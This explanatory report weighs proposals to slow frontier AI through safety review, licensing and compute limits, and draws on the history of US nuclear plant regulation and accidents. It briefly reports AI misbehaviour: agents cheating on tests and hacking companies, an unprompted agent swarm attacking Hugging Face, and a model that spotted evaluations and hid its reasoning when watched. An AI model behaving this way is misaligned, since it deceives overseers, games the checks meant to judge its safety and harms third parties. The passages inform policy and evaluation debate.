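# Slowing AI development through safety review and regulation, and whether it works on countries outside the rules

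## What does it mean to slow AI through safety review?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a few companies build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Since 2022, a growing number of people, including some inside these companies, have argued that AI development should slow down, and safety review is one way they propose to slow it. In a safety review, a developer examines a model's dangers, or lets others examine them, before training the model, using it inside the company, or offering it to the public. The review requires money and staff time and usually causes some delay.

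The argument over slowing AI is about models that do not exist yet. The careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people would go on using ChatGPT or Claude as they do today.

### Who wants more time, and for what

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), wants to use the time gained by slowing AI development mainly for research. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided researchers spend it on alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would also use the time for more careful operations,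 a better understanding of what happens inside the models, and longer testing.

In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws treated recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as a warning shot that made protecting the public more urgent. Relatedly, Amodei writes that society needs time to deliberate about how it will use AI.

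Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the time gained by slowing AI should be used above all for diplomacy. He and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They think very low risk requires many years of slowdown, whereas Amodei speaks of one or two, so supporters of delay can disagree about whether the same measure is large or trivial.

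### Four routes

Disclosure and testing duties are the lightest of the available instruments. A company must write down the risks of its models, report serious incidents and let outsiders test. In passages Lifland quotes from Amodei's follow-up essay of November 2026, Amodei asks for a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and for mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. None of these duties stops a model by itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports such duties but doubts that they would constrain companies much, since the major ones already test their models before release.

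Pre-release review goes further, because the review must end before the developer offers the model to users. Training and internal use may continue during the review. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as pacing, because they do not slow the growth of capabilities. Elon Musk made the same distinction when he endorsed Amodei's essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

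A licensing law for training would forbid a company to train a model until an authority permits it. American law treats nuclear power plants in roughly this way, and both sides of the AI debate cite them because construction stalled while regulatory costs rose. Amodei proposes something weaker, a government power to block releases, training runs and internal uses that present an unacceptable risk. If the authority is slow to act under his proposal, the developer can proceed in the meantime instead of waiting for a licence. The strictest version on record is an outright prohibition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement against building superintelligence before scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories.

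A government can limit the inputs to AI development without judging any particular model. It might cap compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, or restrict how far they may use AI to do AI research. Amodei's "waiting period" is also a limit on inputs, although it resembles a review. For 60 to 90 days after building a significantly more capable model, a company could not use that model to improve future ones. It would therefore go without its most capable model's help on this research for two or three months per generation.

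### One-off delay and slower rate

These routes affect progress differently over several years. A one-off delay postpones each release by a fixed time without changing the rate of progress, while a lasting slowdown reduces the rate itself. Suppose a developer's models score 100 on a capability index and gain 12 points a year. A three-month review before every release would leave the gain at 12 points a year, while a rule that cut the rate of progress by a quarter would reduce it to 9.

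| Capability on offer to users | No rule | Three-month review before release | Progress slower by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | month 12 | month 15 | month 16 |
| 124 | month 24 | month 27 | month 32 |
| 136 | month 36 | month 39 | month 48 |

After one year, the two rules have nearly the same effect. After three years, the review has still caused only a three-month delay, while the slower rate has caused a twelve-month delay. The difference is even larger inside the company, because a pre-release review does not delay the developer's own use of the model. Its engineers have the 112-point model in month 12 with or without the review.

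A fixed delay also holds back more capability when progress is fast. A three-month delay holds back 3 points if capability rises 12 points a year, and 6 points if it rises 24. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated Anthropic in late 2026 and found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Its range, which thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times.

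A wait of fixed length can still slow the rate of progress if it delays something that feeds back into research. Lifland's group modelled the 60 to 90 day waiting period on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. In the median run, AI that fully automates AI research arrives about 2 months later than it otherwise would, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives about 3.5 to 5 months later. The delay is longer for the later milestone, as it would be if progress were slower. These estimates come from a model with very wide distributions, and nobody has yet observed such a rule at work across the industry.

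### From a dismissed idea to a request by the industry

In December 2022, few people openly argued for slowing AI, even among those who feared it. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, challenged that consensus in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She had spent months collecting her colleagues' reasons for not trying, and two of them recur in later debates: that slowing AI is impossible, and that a slowdown would be useless even if someone achieved it.

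To argue that slowing AI is possible, she listed valuable technologies that societies had held back out of caution or ethical concern, including nuclear energy, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. She noted that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed half a million people a year worldwide. Several countries had adopted similar restraints without a treaty. These examples show that societies sometimes hold back a technology despite strong economic incentives, but they don't establish that the same would happen with AI, where far more money is at stake than in most of these cases.

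She rejected the charge that slowing AI is useless, arguing that even a couple of years could matter because safety research and policy work continue in the meantime, relations between states change, and public opinion can turn quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. She also thought people were too ready to assume that a temporary delay is worthless.

Grace answered the arms-race objection with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If the technology is harmless to its makers, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then supposed that any building carries a 50% chance of ruin, in which both players lose ten units. Building alone is now worth −1 on average, because the builder has an even chance of gaining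 or losing ten units and loses one by building. Holding back while the other builds is worth −10, building together is worth −6 each, and nobody loses anything if both hold back. Each player now does best to copy the other. If the chance of ruin is low enough, the ordinary arms race returns, and if it is high enough, neither player should build. Grace said she had made up the numbers. Her point was that whether a rival's existence is a reason to hurry depends on how dangerous the players believe the technology to be.

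Three months later the Future of Life Institute (2023) asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. Amodei now writes that a slowdown made little sense at that time, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from such weak ones. He compares this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Grace had anticipated this argument. If safety research works better on more advanced systems, and only a limited amount of slowing is available, it might be better to save it for later. She thought either earlier or later slowing could turn out better. Amodei is in effect arguing that models are now advanced enough for a slowdown to be worthwhile.

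By July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers had published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for help to make slowing AI possible. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signatory list on 28 July with 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The count had reached 1,224 when thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and by then both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories warn that automating AI research could push capabilities beyond human understanding or control, and that society may need "the option to buy time". Fortune (2026) quotes their request that the American government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. The Decoder, in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, stresses that they are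 not calling for a stop or a pause.

Amodei's essay followed in September. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. One was recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build their successors, which he said had sped up progress drastically since the summer. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. His plan has three steps:

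1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team from outside, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee, so that the team can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law stands in the way of some such agreements, so governments would have to help.
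3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

For the third step, Amodei outlines four ascending levels, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes as running from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He does not expect to reach a full pause, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

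Anthropic's role as messenger also drew criticism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He questioned whether the industry should police itself.

### Delay as the aim and delay as the price

Supporters of safety review disagree about whether delaying AI is its purpose, though hardly anyone wants delay for its own sake. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, treat delay as a drawback. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues propose first defining the point at which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous, and only past that point pushing companies to move resources away from the riskiest work. They want to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and they are not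 certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms.

Lifland doubts that anyone can yet carry out a sound review. Given the state of risk assessment, he expects decisions to block a model to rest on contested judgement calls, so he prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. A case described by 80,000 Hours supports his doubt. Outside testers of OpenAI's model Astra found that it recognised about half of the tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading. The testers could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. If reviews are this unreliable, passing one is weak evidence of safety, and the delay is more valuable than the result.

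The two camps can therefore disagree about whether the same rule succeeded. Grace expected even ignorant regulation to slow AI, since obstructing something takes less understanding than making it run well, and this was reassuring for her purposes. Fist and Khan, however, see counterproductive regulation as one of the main reasons to hesitate.

### The central objection

Rules bind only the developers they cover, so a rival state may continue development and build the same dangerous systems.

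A version of this problem already exists between companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no laboratory can slow down alone without losing customers to its competitors. A national law solves this among the companies it covers by slowing them all, but they still face competitors abroad that it does not cover. Leakage is the general term for regulated activity continuing, growing or relocating outside the area where the rules apply. A Chinese laboratory that trains its next model on schedule is an example of continuation. If it also wins the customers and investors that a delayed American firm has lost, the activity has grown, and if the American firm moves its training abroad, the activity has relocated.

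How much a delay helps rivals depends on the kind of delay. Using the numbers from the table, suppose an unregulated rival is six months behind the regulated developer and also gains 12 points a year. A three-month review before each release halves the gap between their released models, but the gap then stays constant. Slowing the regulated developer's progress by a quarter closes the gap in two years, and the rival leads from then on.

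Donald Trump has opposed a slowdown on these grounds, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei accepts part of this reasoning. According to Sweta Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to widen that lead. But he hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than the six or seven months ChinaTalk estimates the lead to be. ChinaTalk still thinks a slowdown by the United States alone is more compatible with keeping the lead than most people suppose. The example above assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's, but Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, so they may slow down when there is less to learn from.

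## Why did the building of nuclear plants stall in the United States?

American utilities ordered most of their nuclear plants in the 1960s and early 1970s and then stopped. According to the article *Can Nuclear Power Compete?* (2005), they cancelled 100 reactor orders between 1972 and 1982 and placed their last new orders in 1978. The physicist Bernard Cohen wrote in a 1990 book chapter, reposted online as *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012), that no plant ordered since 1974 would be finished. He thought the direct cause was cost, not fear of accidents or radioactive waste. State commissions require utilities to supply power as cheaply as they can, and nuclear plants had become too expensive to build.

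Plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, according to the political scientist Roger Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* By the late 1970s, the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months. Overnight cost, which is the cost of building a plant excluding interest, rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after 1979, in 2010 dollars. Hardly anyone disputes that costs ended the boom, but people disagree about how much of the increase came from safety regulation.

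### Two licences for one plant

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both license their plants and promote the technology. Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* recounts that many people saw this as a conflict of interest. In 1975, Congress moved licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

A utility needed two licences for each plant. It first applied for a construction permit, describing the site and a preliminary design. The commission's staff examined the application and a licensing board held a public hearing. Once it had the permit, the utility could start building while its engineers still had many details to draw. As the plant neared completion, the utility applied for an operating licence based on the final design, and opponents could ask for a second hearing. The owner had therefore spent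 most of the money before the regulator decided whether the plant could run.

Opponents who lost at a hearing could go on to the federal courts. A dispute before construction cost mainly staff time and lawyers' fees, but a dispute at the end kept a nearly finished plant idle while interest built up on its loans. Local governments could also obstruct a plant. In a comment under Pielke's essay, a reader who says he managed the licensing of the Shoreham plant on Long Island for the NRC recalls that the county and the state's governor refused to take part in planning an evacuation. At the very end, the owner also had to put up a new building for three emergency generators because the manufacturer of the original ones had ignored the quality rules. By his account, Shoreham never ran above 5% of its power, and ran at that level for only two days. Politics and a careless supplier both contributed,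 so the licensing rules don't account for the whole loss.

### Calvert Cliffs and environmental review

Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions before making them. The Atomic Energy Commission read the law narrowly. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the commission itself had to weigh each plant's environmental effects, even if nobody raised them at the hearing. Utilities then had to prepare environmental impact statements, which the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* calls complicated and expensive.

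The ruling applied to plants already under way. Pielke cites a 1977 study that counted 88 affected reactors in permitting, construction or licensing. The AEC's revised rules also added "backfit" requirements, which oblige an owner to change a plant or design that the regulator has already approved.

But Calvert Cliffs cannot have started the rise in costs. The American Nuclear Society notes that an AEC report of March 1968 already showed nuclear plants becoming more expensive, and some of the increases affected every kind of power plant, including coal.

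### Requirements that changed during construction

Pielke considers new safety requirements for half-built plants the best-documented cause of the increase. He cites the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, who found that the number of AEC and NRC regulatory guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The guides often applied to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it. More rules followed a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

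Changing a requirement costs much more than the new part. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single faulty drawing affects a project, and a drawing made obsolete by a regulator would have the same effect. The factory sends the drawing back to the designer and stands idle, and the construction crews wait for the factory. The owner pays the designer for the new drawing, the factory and crews for the lost hours, and the lenders for the extra months.

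Their model, which uses equations from Idaho National Laboratory, also shows how rework and low productivity compound. They assume that rework multiplies the amount of work by about 1.33 and that crews get only 75% as much done per hour as on a well-run site. Materials then cost 33% more, site labour costs 77% more (1.33 divided by 0.75 is 1.77), and construction takes about 23% longer.

The federal government kept a detailed database of nuclear plant costs until 1988. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the last edition's list of reasons why costs rose. The list begins with new regulations and standards, followed by the reactions of owners and designers to them. According to the list, designs also kept changing, engineers had too little time to finish drawings before crews needed them, managers were preoccupied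 with inspections, and workers' morale fell. Much of the cost of regulation therefore appeared as supervision, waiting and redrawing, which makes it hard to separate from the cost of bad management.

### ALARA and the harm of small doses

Radiation rules set a maximum dose for a plant's workers and neighbours. The ALARA principle, short for "as low as reasonably achievable", requires the operator to keep doses below that maximum wherever it reasonably can. The principle draws support from the linear no-threshold model, under which the risk of fatal cancer is proportional to the dose, however small, so every reduction prevents some harm and no dose is entirely safe.

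If k is 5% per sievert, the unit of dose, and 1,000 workers each receive a thousandth of a sievert a year, the model predicts 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.05 deaths a year, or one death in 20 years. Shielding that halves the dose would save one life every 40 years. If the regulator values a life at $10 million, the shielding is worth up to $250,000 a year, and an operator can refuse to spend more. All these inputs are illustrative. ALARA has a stopping point when someone sets such a price. Without that price, an inspector can always ask for another improvement, and a designer cannot know in advance when a design is good enough.

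Critics see the lack of a fixed standard as the main problem. In *Where did the turnkey contracts go*, Jack Devanney blames ALARA for the end of turnkey contracts, under which a manufacturer sold a utility a finished plant at a fixed price. He argues that no manufacturer can promise a price if the rules may change before it finishes. His general point is sound, but the dates don't fit his explanation well. American builders started the turnkey plants between 1964 and 1967, and manufacturers stopped offering the contracts before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and before most of the new guides. They had lost money on the early contracts for other reasons.

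In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) defend both ALARA and the linear model, objecting that those who want to discard them have no well-researched and tested alternative. An uncertain model can still be a reasonable basis for caution, particularly when nobody can directly measure the effects of very small doses.

None of the main cost studies estimates ALARA's effect on costs. The rule mainly governs routine radiation doses, whereas many of the expensive changes of the 1970s, such as fire protection and stricter quality control, were meant to prevent accidents. ALARA may have added to builders' uncertainty, but the evidence that it was a leading cause of the stall is weak.

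### The regulatory ratchet

Cohen attributed the growth of the rules to what he called regulatory ratcheting. The NRC added safety requirements when public concern rose but seldom removed any when research showed a danger to be smaller than people had feared. Regulators have an incentive to act this way, because people blame them for accidents at plants they licensed, but hardly anyone blames them when a plant is never built. Anyone who proposes removing a requirement also has to argue in public that the added risk is acceptable.

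Rules that keep getting stricter raise costs in two ways. Stricter rules require more material and more checks in every plant, even if the rules then stay the same for decades. Frequent additions to the rules also force builders to redo work on plants already under construction. A country could in principle have very strict rules and little rework if it settled the rules before building began.

Cohen firmly supported nuclear power, and he gives little credit to requirements that fixed real faults. By Komanoff's count, the number of guides rose almost sevenfold in seven years, which fits the idea of a ratchet, but the count does not measure how much each guide cost or whether it was worthwhile. A young technology may also need many new rules because engineers are still discovering how it fails.

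Measuring risk better might have let the NRC drop requirements that achieved little. Guerra and Khlaaf describe the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated how likely different accidents were and how much harm each would do. Such estimates can show which safeguards matter most. But the study relied on uncertain data and overlooked some causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979.

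### How delay becomes cost

A nuclear plant earns nothing until it opens, while the owner pays interest on the money already spent. Suppose that the plant costs C per kilowatt in wages, materials and equipment, that the owner spends this evenly over T years, and that lenders charge an annual rate r. A dollar spent at time t has grown to e^(r(T−t)) dollars by the opening. Adding up all the dollars gives a total cost of

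C × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

The table applies this to a plant with an overnight cost of $5,000 per kilowatt. The cost, interest rates and building times are illustrative and do not describe any actual plant.

| Interest rate | Cost per kW, built in 5 years | Cost per kW, built in 12 years | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $5,540 | $6,420 | 16% |
| 8% | $6,150 | $8,390 | 37% |
| 12% | $6,850 | $11,180 | 63% |

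At 8% interest, a plant that takes 12 years to build costs 37% more than the same plant built in 5, even if it requires no more steel or hours of work. Actual delays cost even more, because supervisors and engineers stay on the payroll while work is stopped.

A delay also costs more the later it comes. At 8% interest, stretching construction from five years to six adds about $270 per kilowatt. If the plant is finished in five years but then waits a year for permission to run, the added cost is about $510 per kilowatt, because interest accrues on the whole sum. For a plant of a million kilowatts, a common size, that is about $510 million. A year's wait before construction starts adds very little, because the owner has hardly borrowed anything yet. A review of the same length can therefore add very little or hundreds of millions of dollars, depending on how much the developer has already spent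 when it begins.

High interest rates made all this worse. Citing a 1986 federal study, Eash-Gates and colleagues put interest at about 65% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, compared with about 35% for plants begun a decade earlier. Long construction alone would not explain such a high share. In the formula, 12 years of construction at 8% interest gives a share of only 40%, and reaching 65% over the same period takes a rate of about 15%. Regulation may have lengthened construction, but the high rates came from inflation and monetary policy at the time. Because the effects of construction time and interest rates multiply, no fixed part of the interest bill can be attributed to either one.

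### What the cost studies measured

Eash-Gates and colleagues began with the overnight costs (construction costs excluding interest) of 107 American plants. These costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas costs normally fall as an industry gains experience. The researchers then divided the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts to see which had grown between 1976 and 1987, while the reactor's design stayed nominally the same. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. This figure only shows where the money went and doesn't measure the effect of regulation, though some supporters of deregulation cite it as if it did.

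To study causes more directly, the researchers modelled one component, the containment building, which is the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety-related interference with construction, for example by inspectors on site. Safety's full share could be higher, because other design changes were also partly meant to improve safety. But the estimate is weak evidence about what caused the stall, because the building's direct costs were only 3 to 4% of the cost of a plant, and 80% of their increase came after 1987, long after orders for new plants had stopped.

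Forsyth and colleagues compare two typical plants from the same federal database, both entering service in 1987. One represents a well-managed project, with an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and 72 months of construction, and the other the median project, at $2.53 billion and 98 months. Including interest, the difference in cost is $1.31 billion. Their model assigns it to the parties that caused it:

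| Party | Share of extra cost | Share of extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

About 17 of the 22 percentage points attributed to the regulator come from the model's assumption that the regulator caused all rework from unfinished designs. The reason given is that the NRC often ordered design changes in those years. If utilities were partly at fault for starting construction with incomplete drawings, the regulator's share would be smaller.

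The 22% figure may also understate what regulation did to the industry. The well-managed plant of 1987 had to meet the same rules as the median one, so subtracting its cost from the median plant's cost removes any cost the rules imposed on both. The model also leaves out political and legal delays, and it uses an interest rate of 4%, far below the rates of the 1980s. The researchers call it a stylised exercise. It helps to explain why one American plant cost more than another in 1987, but does little to explain why both cost so much more than a plant of 1970.

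The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, compared 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those built worldwide. They found that the increase in American construction costs was an outlier and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. If they are right, something particular to the United States drove up its costs, and regulation is one possible cause.

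Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, criticized the study for using overnight cost, which leaves out interest, a large part of the cost of a slow project. They also argued that the early American plants in the data were too small and too different to reveal a trend, and that in the modern era only South Korea's costs clearly fell, based on unaudited figures from its own utility. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused several distinct things, including the trend in actual costs and the gap between estimated and final costs.

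Each side chose a measure that suits a different question. Overnight cost is better for finding out whether rules made plants physically harder to build, because interest rates do not affect it. An investor deciding whether to order a plant needs the total cost, including interest. Koomey and colleagues agree that stricter regulation after Three Mile Island raised costs, but they do not think the accident alone explains the industry's decline, because it already faced serious economic problems before the accident.

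About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. Pielke reports from the 2016 study that these plants had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. He attributes the difference to rework and redesign. This explanation probably overstates the effect of regulation. Plants that were already years behind schedule were more likely to be unfinished in 1979 than those that had gone well, so troubled projects are overrepresented in the group.

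Outcomes within the group also varied widely. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute. The NRC regulated both this plant and others that cost more than three times as much.

### Demand, management, designs and fuel

Before the 1973 oil shock, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, and utilities planned to double their capacity every ten years. If growth drops to 3%, they need only about a third more capacity after ten years, and many plants on order have no customers. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of the cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island, which is evidence against the accident being the sole cause. Regulation could still have contributed, since the Calvert Cliffs ruling and most of the new guides also came before 1979. Slower demand can also cause delays that look like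 the result of regulation. A utility that no longer needs a plant on time has a reason to build it slowly, which adds to interest costs even if regulators have required nothing.

Poor management is well documented. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite interviews from the period. According to these, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of how managers organised the work. Crews of different trades got in each other's way or waited for materials and tools. Labour productivity fell five to six times faster on nuclear sites than in American construction as a whole. It fell most sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident, so new rules probably contributed to the disorder. A federal analysis cited by Forsyth and colleagues found that costs were 35% lower when the utility managed construction itself instead of hiring a firm to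 do it. Those utilities may have been more experienced, so the arrangement may explain only part of the difference.

Non-standard designs made it hard for builders to learn from one plant to the next. Four companies sold reactors in the United States, and utilities ordered dozens of variants. But standardisation may have helped less than its supporters expect. Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four most common reactor designs and found that costs rose within each one. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Plants with the same reactor differed in other respects, and the later ones faced newer rules, so the comparison doesn't show what a series of identical plants would have cost.

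Cheaper fuels mattered because utilities compare nuclear power with the alternatives, mainly coal in the 1980s and natural gas later. The Berkeley economist Lucas Davis describes a second chance for nuclear power in 2007, when gas prices were at a record high and Congress had approved loan guarantees and other subsidies. The NRC received its first application for a new reactor in almost three decades, and over the following year it received applications for 24 reactors. Gas then became cheap, and utilities finished only two new reactors from this wave, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia.

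Vogtle is also a test of licensing reform. By then the NRC could issue a single licence for construction and operation, so the owner did not have to apply again after construction. The two reactors still cost about $35 billion, against an initial estimate of $14 billion. Pielke summarises a Department of Energy report that attributes the overrun to incomplete engineering at the start, late deliveries, inexperienced workers, and rework on components that failed their tests 40 to 80% of the time. Devanney blames the NRC, which changed its rule on aircraft impacts after the manufacturer, Westinghouse, had signed what it believed was a fixed-price contract. Both accounts can be partly true. Before crews poured any concrete for the reactors, the owners and contractors were already in an $800 million dispute over late regulatory approvals, as Forsyth and colleagues report, and in separate litigation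 over excavation costs.

The evidence indicates that regulation contributed substantially to the stall, especially rules that changed while plants were under construction, but it is not enough to determine how much of the stall regulation caused. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates would probably have ended many projects even under stable rules, though stable rules might have made more of the remaining plants affordable.

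### The loosening since 2024

If regulation was the main obstacle, relaxing it should bring construction back. The United States began testing this in July 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which reduced fees for some applicants and required the NRC to revise its mission so that licensing would not needlessly limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a full revision of the NRC's rules, with an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. He also told the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model.

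Other changes bypass the NRC or reduce environmental review. Just Security reports that executive orders moved significant licensing authority to the Department of Energy, which also promotes nuclear power. The White House withdrew its general regulations on environmental review in February 2025 and left each agency to write its own procedures. Congress had already set page and time limits for these reviews in 2023.

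In November 2024 the NRC allowed Kairos Power to build a small demonstration plant in Tennessee, and in May 2025 it approved a small reactor design from NuScale. Both approvals came after the ADVANCE Act, but the companies had applied before it, so the approvals are weak evidence that the new rules work. An approved design is also a long way from a working plant. Small modular reactors are meant to be partly assembled in factories. Guerra and Khlaaf count 62 still at the design stage worldwide and only five in operation after decades of work. Large plants often take ten to twenty years to develop, so it will be years before anyone can compare construction costs under the old and new rules.

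Even if orders for new plants revived, it would be hard to tell how much was due to the looser rules and how much to technology companies' demand for electricity for AI data centres. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a forecast that the power demand of data centres will grow by 160% by 2030. A fall in the hours and materials that each plant requires would be better evidence for the effect of the rules.

Critics object most strongly to regulators' loss of independence. Just Security argues that giving licensing power to the Department of Energy recreates the conflict of interest that Congress ended in 1975. It compares the danger to regulators letting Boeing certify much of its own work on the 737 MAX before two fatal crashes. Guerra and Khlaaf add that political pressure may lead regulators to accept higher radiation exposure, and that an accident could make the public lose trust in the whole industry.

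Just Security also doubts that the changes will save as much time as their supporters hope. State utility commissions, water authorities and local zoning boards will still examine each project, and opponents who think the federal review is not thorough enough can sue. The article warns that each time the promised speed fails to appear, another of the remaining reviews could become a target for removal.

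Pielke proposes a narrower reform, in which regulators could order changes during construction only after finding a substantial hazard, and builders would repeat a few standard designs. This would address the best-documented source of rework without lowering the standard for new plants or reducing the NRC's independence. The drawback is that a plant might open with a known but moderate fault that regulators would previously have made its owner fix.

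## Do accidents and public incidents slow a technology?

Many people who want to slow AI doubt that argument alone will do it. They expect a visible accident to alarm the public and push governments to adopt rules that years of warnings did not bring. Phil Aroneanu directs Irreplaceable, which began a seven-figure campaign in December 2026 to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), he said that even people who would leave AI unregulated know their position is hard to defend, and that when it gives way, the change will be dramatic.

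People often blame nuclear power's decline on three world-famous accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Other causes also contributed, so judging an accident's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

### Three Mile Island

The American nuclear boom was already ending before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Utilities placed their last order for a plant in 1978, and 40% of all cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, as Hultman and Koomey note in *Three Mile Island* (2013). In an earlier analysis, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause…?* (2011), they also found that the government issued no construction permits after 1979. This is weak evidence that the accident had an effect, because there were hardly any new orders left to permit.

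The accident could have caused some of the other 60% of cancellations, which came later, but many of those plants had already lost their expected customers. A utility's reserve margin is its capacity beyond peak demand, as a share of peak demand, and utilities usually aim for 15 to 20%. The national margin reached 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and it stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984. At 35%, a utility with a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts has at least 1,500 megawatts more than it needs, which is more than a large reactor produces. Interest rates also peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. Even without the accident, few utilities would have had reason to order a reactor in the early 1980s.

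The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island probably mattered more for plants that were already half built. The shortest construction time was about five years for plants begun between 1966 and 1972. It rose sharply for plants begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974, and then fell. Koomey and Hultman suggest that the plants begun in 1973 and 1974 were far enough along in 1979 for new rules to force expensive changes, while builders could still alter later plants cheaply. They call this suggestive, not conclusive. Stricter enforcement of old rules may also have contributed, and some of the added cost went toward making reactors safe.

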